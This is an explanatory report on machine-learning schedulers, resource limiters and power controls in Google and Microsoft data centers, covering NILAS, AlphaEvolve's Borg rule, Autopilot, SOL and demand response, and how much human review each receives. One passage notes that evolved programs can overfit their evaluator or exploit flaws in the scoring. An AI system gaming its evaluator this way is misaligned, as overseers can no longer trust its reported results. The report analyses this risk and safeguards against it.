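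The model identified 70 percent of the virtual machines that ran for more than a week, and 99 percent of the machines it predicted would run that long did. Updating the predictions as machines run matters because the model missed the other 30 percent. A score combining the two measures was 0.8 for new virtual machines and rose above 0.9 once they had completed 40 percent of their eventual lifetime.

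### NILAS, LAVA and LARS

Ling and colleagues designed three algorithms that use these predictions. The first, Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling (NILAS), estimates when each possible server will become empty. It does this by re-predicting the remaining life of every virtual machine on the server and taking the longest. It then calculates how much the new virtual machine would delay that moment:

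delay = max(new virtual machine's exit time − server's exit time, 0)

Suppose the new virtual machine is expected to run for 5 hours. Server A is expected to be empty in 6 hours, so placing the machine there would not delay its emptying. Server B is expected to be empty in 3 hours and 50 minutes, so placing the machine there would delay its emptying by 70 minutes. NILAS groups these delays into bands and ranks A ahead of B. If two servers fall in the same band, Borg uses its normal packing rule to choose between them.

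Re-prediction matters when a virtual machine outlasts its original estimate. Suppose a virtual machine predicted to finish in 5 hours has been running for a day. A scheduler using only the first prediction would treat the server as soon to be empty and avoid placing long-running virtual machines there. NILAS would estimate that the machine will run for another 4 days, and could fill the server's free space with virtual machines predicted to last a few days.

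This correction can also keep a server from ever becoming empty. When one virtual machine overruns its predicted exit time, NILAS sets a later exit time for the server and adds virtual machines predicted to exit around then. Some of those may overrun too, which delays the server's exit time again.

The second algorithm, Lifetime Aware VM Allocation (LAVA), reduces this risk by mixing long and short lifetimes. It sorts virtual machines into four classes: under 1 hour, 1 to 10 hours, 10 to 100 hours, and 100 to 1,000 hours. A server first fills with virtual machines of one class. Once more than 90 percent of its processors or memory is in use, it receives only virtual machines from shorter classes. Because these should last at most about a tenth as long, even a large prediction error is unlikely to keep the server occupied past its deadline. If the server passes its deadline anyway, LAVA moves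 it up to the next class.

The third algorithm, Lifetime-Aware Rescheduling (LARS), sets the order in which Google moves virtual machines off a server to clear it for maintenance or to consolidate free space. The virtual machines are moved while running, which interrupts each one for seconds at most and uses capacity on both servers. LARS moves those with the longest remaining life first, so some of the others finish before they need to be moved.

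### What Google deployed and what it simulated

Of the three, Google reports running only NILAS in production, where it has been since early 2024. In October 2025, Worah and Maas still described the LAVA and LARS results as simulations. The summary of Ling and colleagues' paper is easy to misread on this point because it uses the name LAVA for the whole approach, which it describes as running in production.

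| Algorithm | Type of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NILAS | Five production pilots | 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points more empty servers |
| NILAS | Production across the fleet, one family of virtual machines | 4 points more empty servers |
| NILAS | Simulation of 24 pools | 6.1 points more empty servers |
| LAVA | Simulation of the same 24 pools | 6.5 points more empty servers |
| Microsoft's method, as rebuilt by Google | Simulation of the same 24 pools | 5.0 points more empty servers |
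| LARS | Simulation of two one-month periods | 4.3% and 4.6% fewer migrations |

The best evidence comes from three pilots in which Google split a pool's servers in half and used NILAS in only one half. Both halves ran at the same time, so a general change in demand should have affected them similarly. The gains were 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points, and Ling and colleagues could not explain why they varied so much between pools.

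In the other two pilots, Google used NILAS throughout the pool and compared the result with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without it. The gains were 4.9 and 6.1 points, but the margins of error were wide, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 9.2 for the first. That pilot also reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3 percent and stranded memory by about 2 percent, again with wide intervals.

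The simulations replayed seven weeks of production records through Borg's real scheduling code. With perfect knowledge of every lifetime, NILAS would have gained 9.5 points instead of 6.1, so prediction errors eliminated about a third of the possible benefit. Microsoft's method would have gained 7.5 points instead of 5.0 with the same knowledge.

Re-prediction limits the damage from an error but does not undo it. Unless Google migrates the long-running virtual machine, the server remains occupied, and the scheduler can only make better use of the space around it. The LARS simulation had no prediction errors because it used the true lifetimes from the records, so the savings with real predictions would probably be smaller.

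### Putting the model inside Borg

The project began in 2020, and Ling and colleagues soon had working models and simulations. Most of the remaining time went into making the system fit for production.

Google first considered running the model on separate servers, as Microsoft had done. But Borg would have been scheduling those servers, so if the model failed, Borg could have stopped too and been unable to restart it. Google instead compiled the model into Borg. A prediction takes about 9 microseconds, which is fast enough to repeat often.

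The model goes through the same release process as any other change to Borg, so Google tries each new version on a small part of the fleet before extending it. In one early deployment, monitoring helped reveal that Borg was calling the model incorrectly. The model needs retraining about once a month because customers start new kinds of work and change how they use existing ones.

NILAS also has limited influence over each decision. Borg compares servers on an ordered list of criteria and moves to the next criterion only if there is a tie. Google placed NILAS near the bottom of the list, just above the packing rule, so a lifetime prediction cannot override a more important goal such as spreading a job across several points of failure. Google records how often NILAS breaks a tie but has not published the number.

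### How AlphaEvolve writes a rule

AlphaEvolve, the AI system that wrote Borg's scoring rule, never takes part in a placement decision. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it uses large language models to rewrite a program again and again in search of a higher score:

1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores each new version.
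2. The software selects earlier versions from a database and gives them to a language model with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version, often on a small test first and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. The database stores the result. Later rounds build mainly on the best versions but keep some variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

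For Borg, AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using. A simulator evaluated candidate rules by replaying past records of jobs and machines from across Google's fleet. Google then tested the winning rule on more recent records not used in the search, to check that it hadn't merely been fitted to the old ones.

Novikov and colleagues print the rule in full:

```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
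  cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
  mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

  return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                 mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                 cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Despite their names, the two "residuals" are the shares of a machine's free processors and free memory that the job would take. If c is the processor share and m is the memory share, the rule is

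score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more than 2 when they differ, so a machine scores well if the job would use up its processors and memory at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 8 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room for it.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 16 cores, 64 GB | 8 cores, 128 GB |
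| Processor share, c | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Memory share, m | 32/64 = 0.5 | 32/128 = 0.25 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3.0 | −(1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.5 |
| Free after the job | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0 cores, 96 GB |

Machine A has the higher score, so the job goes there and leaves room for another identical job. On Machine B, the job would have taken the last free cores, so no other job could have used the remaining 96 gigabytes of memory.

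When the shares are balanced, the rule gives a higher score to the machine with more room, so it does not simply pack machines as tightly as possible. A third machine with exactly 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free would be a perfect fit but would score −4, below Machine A. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and machines, so it may not work as well elsewhere. Borg's final choice also depends on other objectives.

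### Measuring the 0.7 percent

Google installed the rule across its entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would equal about 7,000 machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, published in May 2025, reports that the rule had already been in production for more than a year.

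Novikov and colleagues report that fleet-wide measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't describe those measurements, give a margin of error, or say how much the gain varied between data centers. Ling and colleagues point out that constant changes in workloads and capacity make it hard to attribute an improvement to a new scheduling method, so they divided pools in half. Google may have tested AlphaEvolve's rule as carefully, but the published evidence for NILAS is stronger.

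Measuring stranded capacity also requires a simulation, even on live machines. Ling and colleagues' method, like Reidys and colleagues' estimate for Azure, simulates filling the pool with a typical mix of virtual machines, so the result depends on the mix. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether they used this method.

The savings from NILAS and AlphaEvolve's rule shouldn't be added together, because both reduce stranding in the same scheduler and might recover some of the same capacity.

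The 0.7 percent is still unusual evidence. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, compared scheduling policies written by language models and found that only AlphaEvolve's had reported production use. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule came from an early version of the system, at least two and a half years ago. Novikov and colleagues found that the system's results improve with stronger language models, so the rule is weak evidence of how well current models would do on the same problem.

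### Why Google chose readable code

Google considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose machines. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no performance figures for reinforcement learning.

The rule has four inputs, so if jobs start piling up on the wrong machines, an engineer can take one job and two machines and work out by hand why one machine scored higher. An engineer can also find some faults without running the rule. For example, it divides by both shares, so it would fail for a job that requested no memory, and the engineer can check in advance that Borg never gives it such a job.

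AlphaEvolve's rule is readable, but it doesn't account for how long a job will run, so it would give the same score to a machine that is about to become empty and one that will be busy for weeks. NILAS can distinguish the two, but it uses 2,000 trees with up to 32 nodes each, too many for a person to follow in full.

Google required the lifetime model to be explainable. Ling and colleagues first tried a table of survival curves, which anyone could look up, but it was less accurate and took up too much space. They chose decision trees as the best combination of accuracy and explainability. Engineers can measure how strongly each input affects the trees' predictions, even if they cannot trace every path.

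### Comparing the authority of the two systems

| | NILAS | AlphaEvolve's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | Choice between servers that tie on more important criteria | Ranking of machines that can run the job |
| How much of the fleet it covers | One family of virtual machines | All of it |
| What can change its behavior | A newly trained model, about once a month | New code |
| What people can check first | Test results and the influence of each input | The entire rule |

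Neither system can change itself. The lifetime predictions change as virtual machines keep running, but the decision trees that produce them stay fixed until Google releases a new version. NILAS is therefore less autonomous than a cooling controller that learns from its own experiments, such as BCOOLER. Engineers can test each version before its release, although they can't foresee every combination of inputs it will receive.

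AlphaEvolve's rule applies more widely, but Borg limits the harm it could do. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so Novikov and colleagues call the resulting placements "effectively correct by construction." A poor rule would never put a job on a machine that is too small, but it could reduce efficiency in every data center at once by stranding resources or crowding busy programs together.

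AlphaEvolve improves whatever the evaluator measures, so the people who write the evaluator also have a lot of influence. Shen and colleagues warn that a program can score well in a simulator and still break requirements or cost more in real use. They also found that evolved policies can overfit the evaluator, and that some studies had reported programs exploiting flaws in the scoring. Reading the finished rule can reveal an obvious trick but may not reveal that the simulator left something out.

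Engineers can reduce this risk by having the AI write less of the program. *Vulcan* (2025) limits a language model to writing a function that scores each option. It applied this method to spot virtual machines, which are cheap but may become unavailable at any time. The resulting rules outperformed the best existing rule across 21,600 test cases. Google similarly used AlphaEvolve to write one scoring function for Borg and left the rest of the scheduler unchanged.

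### Does AlphaEvolve improve its own successors?

Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has made training more efficient for the language models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues describe four changes to Google's computing systems, each checked in a different way.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Borg's scoring rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Simulation, then recent records kept out of the search |
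| How a program divides up large matrix multiplications | 23% faster on average; 1% less training time for Gemini | Tests on half of the collected input sizes, kept out of the search |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Unnecessary bits removed | Formal tests of the circuit's function and validation by chip designers |
| Code for running a language model on graphics processors | 32% faster in its central part | Random inputs, then confirmation by experts that it works for all inputs |

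The matrix multiplication result supports the claim most directly, because the faster program went into training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. But the gain is small. If making the program 23 percent faster cuts total training time by 1 percent, the program must account for only about 5 percent of that time, and even eliminating it would save no more than that.

The other changes have a weaker connection to training. The graphics-processor code serves a model that is already trained. Borg's rule frees processors and memory that any of Google's programs could use, and it does not account for AI chips. Google's standard design tools independently produced the same circuit simplification, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement does not mention that the tools produced it too.

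Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that a cycle of improvement took months. Between cycles, people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided whether to use the result, and they could stop the process at any of these points. People did not approve each version during the search, and reading every one would be impractical. The payments company Klarna, for example, used AlphaEvolve to test nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or almost 300 a day.

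### Changes in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports that the system has become a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. Another of its rules made Google's Spanner database write 20 percent less extra data.

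The update gives no new figure for scheduling. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) had repeated the 0.7 percent figure in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* in December, without saying whether Google had measured it again. It is therefore unclear whether the original rule still runs in Borg or whether AlphaEvolve has since written a better one. The update also does not identify who reviewed the new chip designs and database rules.

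Borg's rule stays the same until someone replaces it, and AlphaEvolve can produce a better version only if someone starts another search. Pushmeet Kohli, a chief scientist at Google, has written of plans to bring "self-improving algorithms" to more problems, but that phrase does not describe Borg's rule.

In July, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists four steps: define the problem, write the scoring function, run the search, and deploy the result directly to production. Human review is not one of the steps, so each customer has to decide how much review to do. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

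Human review has also changed across Google. In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in fall 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Pichai said engineers approve this code, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that they now do this while supervising groups of AI agents, rather than prompting an AI for each piece of code.

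Google therefore still formally requires an engineer's approval, but the review behind it may be less thorough than before. An engineer can understand every line of a short piece of scoring code, but has much more to read when reviewing the output of several agents and may rely more on automated tests, some of which an AI may also have written. Google has not published how long reviews take, how often engineers reject AI-written code, or whether Borg has stricter rules than other software.

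Researchers are also developing schedulers that would leave less time for review. *Autopoiesis* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own policy for serving language models as conditions change. The researchers used records from the Swiss AI Center, where a mixed group of graphics processors serves several models. The evolved policy spent 122 seconds on scheduling and machine reconfiguration, while a conventional policy spent 188 seconds. The conventional policy's total time was about 1.2 times as long as the evolved policy's.

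Such a system would use AlphaEvolve's method on the timescale of a live controller. A person could read each new policy's code, but waiting for that review would delay the response to changing demand. An operator could instead approve in advance the limits on what the policy may change, as cooling operators do with setpoints, and leave the rest to automated checks.

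## Learned limits on capacity and power: production evidence

Some learned systems decide how much processor time, memory or electricity a job may use, rather than where it runs. Their mistakes affect users more directly than poor placement does, because a program slows down with too little processor time and crashes with too little memory.

### How Autopilot sets a limit

To avoid slowdowns and crashes, users of Google's Borg set their tasks' limits higher than necessary, even though Google charges internal teams for what they reserve. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets these limits automatically.

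Autopilot summarizes each job's past resource use in five-minute intervals. For memory, it keeps the highest reading in each interval, because exceeding the limit even briefly can kill a task. It doesn't apply what it learns about one job to another.

The simpler of its two methods gives older readings less weight:

weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

Autopilot weights memory readings with a half-life of 48 hours, so a reading from two days ago counts half as much as a current one. For most large jobs, it recommends a memory limit 10 to 15 percent above the 98th percentile of use, which it calculates with extra weight on periods of heavy use. It then applies the highest recommendation from the past hour, so limits rise quickly and fall slowly.

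The second method runs many small models that differ in their safety margins and in how fast they discount old readings. Each model tests every possible limit and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = w₁ × (readings above the limit) + w₂ × (readings below it) + w₃ × (1 if the limit changes, otherwise 0)

Autopilot follows the model whose limits would have cost least over the job's recent history, with a penalty for switching models.

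In an invented example, a job has 100 recent memory readings, of which 60 are 8 gigabytes, 38 are 10 and two are 16. Each reading below the limit adds a 1-point penalty, and the example omits the penalty for changing the limit.

| Limit | Readings above | Readings below | Cost at 10 points per reading above | Cost at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 40 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| 10 GB | 2 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
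| 16 GB | 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

At 10 points the model sets a limit of 10 gigabytes, which allows two overruns, and at 20 points it sets a limit of 16 gigabytes. Google's engineers set these weights by replaying records of past jobs. The weights roughly compare the cost of failures with the cost of machines, so the engineers decide how much risk of a crash to accept to save a machine before the software calculates the limit.

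Autopilot can calculate from a job's recorded memory use how well every other limit would have worked, so it does not need to experiment as BCOOLER did. The exception is a task that ran out of memory, because nobody can tell how much more it would have used.

### Unused memory and crashes

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over one month. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard memory limit, but kills a task that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine is running short of memory.

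| How the job got its memory limit | Average share of the limit left unused | Days without a memory crash | Job-days with serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, weighted history | 31% | Over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | Over 99.5% | 98 |

Rzadca and colleagues counted a job-day, meaning one job running for one day, as serious if at least five of the job's tasks ran out of memory, or at least a seventh of them if that was more. A job that uses 10 gigabytes of memory would reserve about 18.5 gigabytes if 46 percent of the reservation went unused, and about 13 gigabytes if 23 percent did.

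The machine-learning method caused 0.013 crashes per task per day, compared with 0.002 for the simpler method, but it caused fewer serious crashes. Rzadca and colleagues intended this tradeoff. Many Google jobs run spare copies of each task and can lose one without users noticing, so the software saves memory on those jobs and risks fewer crashes on others.

The jobs in the four groups were not assigned at random. Owners may have kept manual limits on the jobs that were hardest to predict, and Autopilot gives all its jobs soft limits, which could prevent some crashes on their own. To check, Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. The unused share fell from 75 percent in the month before the switch to 20 percent in the month after. Idle memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of job-days with any memory crash fell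 from 348 to 48. This comparison is more convincing, although it leaves out jobs that tried Autopilot and went back.

Google ran randomized tests only on small groups, because moving a large production job to Autopilot required its owner's consent.

### Who can overrule Autopilot

By 2020 Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for 48 percent of the resources used across Google's fleet. Google had made it the default for new jobs and for existing jobs that needed up to about 10 machines, though owners could opt out. Owners can set upper and lower bounds on the limits or supply their own formula. For jobs still under manual control, a dashboard shows what Autopilot would have done, so owners can judge it before switching.

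Nobody approves Autopilot's individual limit changes. Autopilot left limits unchanged on about 70 percent of job-days and made no more than seven changes on 99 percent of job-days. If a task's new limit no longer fits on its machine, Borg evicts lower-priority tasks to make room, and those may belong to other teams that never opted in to Autopilot.

Google introduces each new version of the method in stages. Engineers test it on old records, then run it in production without applying its recommendations, then let it set limits for a few users in one cluster. They then extend it one cluster at a time, hours apart. If it fails in one cluster, the affected services can send their traffic to other clusters.

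Automatic limits can hide a fault or expose one. In one case, a new release of a manually managed job leaked memory, causing crashes, and an engineer raised the limit two hours after the first alarm. Rzadca and colleagues think Autopilot would have raised it in time to prevent the crashes. But it would also have kept giving memory to a broken program until the job reached its quota or a maximum set by its owner. Another team blamed Autopilot for repeated crashes, then found weeks later that its own program had been writing to the wrong part of memory.

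### Promising more than a machine has

Autopilot reduces waste by shrinking reservations, whereas overcommitment leaves them alone and relies on predictions of actual use.

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a central service for such predictions, which Cortez, Bonde and colleagues described in *Resource Central* in 2017. They studied how many virtual machines Azure customers started together, how long the machines ran and how much of their resources they used, so that schedulers and power managers could act on the patterns. The service trains its models away from the servers, on records from all of them, and other software requests predictions as needed.

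Google has tried predicting the peak use of a whole machine instead of adding up predictions for each task. This helps in cases such as a server with 40 processor cores where each task reserves 8. Without overcommitment, that server can hold at most five tasks.

Suppose a machine has 40 cores and already runs six tasks, and the scheduler has promised each task 8 cores, or 48 in total. Each task uses 6 cores at its busiest and 3 at other times. Adding the six peaks gives 36 cores, which leaves 4, too few for a seventh task. But three of the tasks are busy by day and three by night, so together they use at most 3 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 27 cores. That leaves 13, so the scheduler can accept a seventh task and still have 5 cores to spare if the new task uses all 8 of its own.

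Google has now promised 56 cores on this server. If some event makes all seven tasks need 6 cores at once, they need 42 in total, and each runs about 5 percent slower. If they all need their full reservations, each gets 71 percent of what Google promised. If the shortage were in memory instead of processors, some of the tasks would crash.

Google tried policies of this kind on production machines running its internal work, according to a paper listed on Krzysztof Rzadca's Google Research page. Usable processor capacity rose by 10 to 16 percent compared with no overcommitment. Rzadca and colleagues warn that overcommitment can make the slowest responses of user-facing services much slower, so it suits batch work better. Microsoft's more recent system, Coach, also takes the time of day into account.

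### SOL's checks on a learning agent

Central predictions are too slow for some decisions. A program that lends out idle processor cores may have to return them within milliseconds, so it has to learn on the server itself, from customers' programs that nobody has tested it on. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a Microsoft framework for building such programs, called agents, which are small, single-purpose and do not use language models. Azure had 77 agents managing its servers at the time. None learned on the server, but Wang and colleagues judged that 35 percent belonged to types that could benefit from doing so.

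SOL splits each agent into a model, which learns and predicts, and a controller, which acts. The two run separately, so the controller can still take a safe action when the model is stuck. The developer has to write a check for each way the agent could fail.

One of the three agents they built decides when to run a processor faster than normal. Every second it measures how many instructions the processor completes, then chooses a speed of 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz, with a random choice 10 percent of the time so that it keeps learning. Its checks work like this:

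- **Data.** The agent discards readings outside the possible range. If too few good readings remain, SOL sends the controller a cautious default, which here is normal speed.
- **Model.** The agent compares the benefit it got from higher speeds over the last ten seconds with what it would expect at normal speed. If the benefit is too small, SOL blocks the model's predictions and sends the default, while the model goes on learning and can recover.
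- **Timing.** Every prediction has an expiry time. After five seconds without a fresh one, the controller returns to normal speed.
- **Effects.** The controller measures how much useful work the processor is doing, without consulting the model. If the processor has been mostly idle, the controller restores normal speed and stops until activity picks up.

Site engineers can also run a cleanup function at any time. It stops the agent and undoes its changes, and they can use it without knowing how the agent works.

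Wang and colleagues deliberately caused faults on one server and compared each agent with and without the relevant checks.

| Agent | Fault | Without the checks | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 5% of readings invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Processor speed | Model always picks the top speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Processor speed | Prediction 30 seconds late | 36% more power | 3% more power |
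| Core lending | Model learns from misleading readings | Slowest responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| Memory placement | Usage pattern keeps changing | Met its target 66% of the time | Met it 90% of the time |

The memory agent moves rarely used data to slower memory. In its test with only the effects check, the agent sometimes took several minutes to correct a bad decision, because it could react only after the program's performance had dropped. The model check prevented the bad decision by blocking the predictions that led to it.

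These tests ran on a single machine and used faults the designers had in mind when they wrote the checks. A developer could still let a harmful agent through by setting a threshold badly. The fallback is easier to trust than in a cooling plant, because a processor returns to normal speed almost at once, while an overheating hall may need minutes to recover.

### Google's daily limits on flexible work

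Capacity limits can also control electricity use. Some of Google's internal work, such as processing videos, can wait as long as it finishes within a day. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses capacity limits to delay this work until the local grid is cleaner. The system does not delay Search, Maps or customers' virtual machines.

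Each day, the system sets hourly limits for the next day on the total processor capacity each cluster may allocate. When the limit is low, Borg queues flexible jobs and may stop some that are running. Borg's placement rules stay the same.

The system first predicts each cluster's urgent work for every hour and its total flexible work for the day, using weighted averages of past weeks and a correction for the previous day's error. Daily totals are much easier to predict than the arrival times of individual jobs. An outside company forecasts the carbon emissions per unit of electricity, and another model estimates power use from processor use, with an average error below 5 percent for most of the equipment.

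An optimizer then chooses the hourly limits that minimize

(price of carbon × expected emissions) + (price of peak power × highest expected power)

added up over all clusters. Suppose a cluster's flexible work draws a steady 1 megawatt, and the grid emits 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for six hours around midday and 0.3 otherwise. Halving the flexible work at midday moves 3 megawatt-hours to cleaner hours and avoids 600 kilograms of emissions. Spread over the other 18 hours, the delayed work adds only 0.17 megawatts. Squeezed into the three cleanest hours, it would add a full megawatt and might create a new peak, which the second term discourages.

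People at Google set the two prices and decide which kinds of work can wait. They also allow each cluster to run short of capacity for its flexible work on at most about one day a month. To meet that target, the optimizer leaves room for more work than it expects, based on its errors over the previous 90 days. If a cluster's demand comes close to the limit two days in a row, the system stops limiting that cluster for a week. The optimizer also has to stay under the power caps in some campuses' energy contracts.

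Google tested the system more rigorously than it tested Autopilot. Each day for two months in 2021, the company randomly chose which clusters to limit. Radovanović and colleagues published results for one campus, where limited clusters used 1 to 2 percent less power in the hours with the highest emissions.

Power reductions varied widely between clusters. In one cluster with predictable demand, power fell by about 8 percent for six hours. In another, where forecasts were less certain, the same drop lasted only three hours. Power barely changed in a third cluster because it had so little flexible work. On any given day, the system cannot limit about a tenth of clusters because they are too full or have too little data.

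Radovanović and colleagues did not calculate how much carbon the system saved. When they allowed deeper and longer cuts, some jobs apparently moved to other clusters, where the electricity could have been cleaner or dirtier. The drop in one cluster's power use can therefore overstate the benefit, as can a cooling controller's measured savings when some of the cooling load moves to the next room.

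### Reducing AI work when the grid is strained

Google later adapted this system to help electricity suppliers through shortages, a practice called demand response. The grid operator first warns Google of an expected problem, such as a storm, according to *Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers* (Mehra and Hasegawa, 2023). Google then alerts its planning system, and an algorithm generates hour-by-hour limits on non-urgent work at the affected sites. Google delays some of that work and moves some to data centers on other grids. Mehra and Hasegawa do not say whether a person has to approve the alert.

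| | Daily carbon limits | Grid emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Google predicts its own work; an outside company predicts emissions | The utility or grid operator predicts the shortage |
| Algorithm | Sets hourly limits for the next day | Sets hourly limits for the duration of the event |
| People's decisions | Which work can wait, and the prices of carbon and peak power | Which sites take part, and on what terms |
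| Contract | Caps the power of some campuses | Commits Google to reduce its demand |

The early trials delayed tasks such as video processing. In 2024 Google also reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in Omaha, and in 2025 it signed its first agreements covering such work, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, according to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. A 2024 US Energy Department report, cited in Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*, found no American data centers other than Google's adjusting their operation to the grid.

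By March 2026 Google had contracts with five utilities that made 1 gigawatt of its demand available for reduction, as Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*. Terrell does not report how much power Google has actually cut, and Wittenberg (2026), in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*, reports that Google will not disclose the exact terms. Google reduced demand at an Oklahoma site during a winter storm in early 2026 at the local power authority's request. A Google manager told Latitude Media that the earlier trials had consistently worked, but declined to give figures.

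The Indiana contract, which covers one site in Fort Wayne, shows the incentives more clearly. New Project Media's *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning* reports that Google earns bill credits based on how much it actually cuts its power use, so an algorithm that promised more than it delivered would cost Google money. The larger reward is a faster grid connection. Tom Wilson of the Electric Power Research Institute told Wittenberg that flexible sites can connect months or years sooner.

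Wittenberg cites a 2025 Duke University estimate that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand with little new capacity if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum annual use at the busiest times. That equals about 22 hours a year at full power, and the average interruption would last 1.7 hours. Tyler Norris, who wrote the paper, has since joined Google.

Google is more cautious about how often it can do this. *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (Barnard, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Google told MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, that flexibility is finite and best kept for emergencies and the periods just before them. In June Google agreed to fund a 100-megawatt program that pays other customers to shift their power use. Google's head of data center energy said this is often faster and cheaper than adjusting the company's own sites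 (Lutz, 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant*). Even so, in September Google joined NVIDIA and the software company Emerald AI in an alliance to promote flexible data centers (Stan, 2026, *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres*).

### Buying machines and building sites

Google can reverse a bad processor limit in seconds and a bad daily limit within days, but building a data center commits the company for decades. The software that sets daily limits does not make that decision, and Radovanović and colleagues describe it as independent of long-term planning.

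A learned system can still influence purchases without having the authority to make them, because it changes the demand data that planners use. If daily limits lower a cluster's peak power, or Autopilot reduces what jobs reserve, planners see less demand and can put off buying capacity. Rzadca and colleagues say that tighter limits on high-priority jobs slow the future expansion of Google's infrastructure. Neither paper explains how Google turns a demand forecast into an order for servers, who signs the order, or whether software places any routine orders by itself.

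Approvals of new sites are easier to trace because utilities file their contracts with state regulators. In March 2026 the Michigan utility DTE filed a 20-year contract to supply a 1-gigawatt Google data center. Argus Media's *Google, DTE deal hints at new power framework* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay the full cost of 1,600 megawatts of renewable power and 480 megawatts of batteries. In April, according to Legalectric's *Google Data Centers ESA Comment Period* (2026), Minnesota's regulator was considering two more Google contracts, and the state's commerce department wanted to hire experts to study who would pay the connection costs.

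The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) describes the commission's conditional approval of contracts for another customer, Green Chile Ventures. The company must pay over 15 years for 1,383 megawatts of energy storage, enough to match its contracted demand. The commission also told DTE to analyze how to protect other customers from some of the added costs.

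These conditions partly guard against wrong forecasts. John Dabiri, a Caltech professor who worked on a 2024 federal report about data center power, told Wittenberg that people had worried utilities would build power plants for data centers that never arrived. The sums depend heavily on such forecasts. Indiana Michigan Power expects its peak demand to grow by 8.3 percent a year from 2024 to 2034, mainly because of data centers, according to Power Magazine. At that rate, peak demand would more than double.

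## Incident reports: what happens when cooling or automation fails

None of the operators' incident reports described below attributes an outage to a machine-learning controller for cooling, scheduling or capacity. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because operators publish few reports and seldom explain how the software involved makes decisions. Failures of conventional equipment and software are better documented, and they suggest how long staff have to act, which backups fail together, and how far a bad command can spread.

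### What operators disclose

Amazon Web Services (AWS) commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. It lists 18 summaries, for events from 2011 to 2025. Microsoft once published a review of every issue it had announced publicly, but since June 2022 it has reviewed only broad ones, according to its *Azure status history* (2025). If a learned controller broke a temperature limit and the backup rules restored cooling, customers would notice nothing, and neither company would have to publish anything.

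Published reports can also leave out the kind of software involved. In April 2024, traffic through a Microsoft network site in London slowed or timed out during six short periods. Microsoft (2024) traced the problem to a recent update to its automatic load-balancing algorithm, which distributed traffic badly under heavy load, but did not say whether the algorithm used machine learning.

An "AI incident" may not involve AI control. *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes batteries, generators and cooling units that wore out early because AI programs draw power unevenly. The AI programs were the electrical load, and the entry does not attribute the damage to a learned controller.

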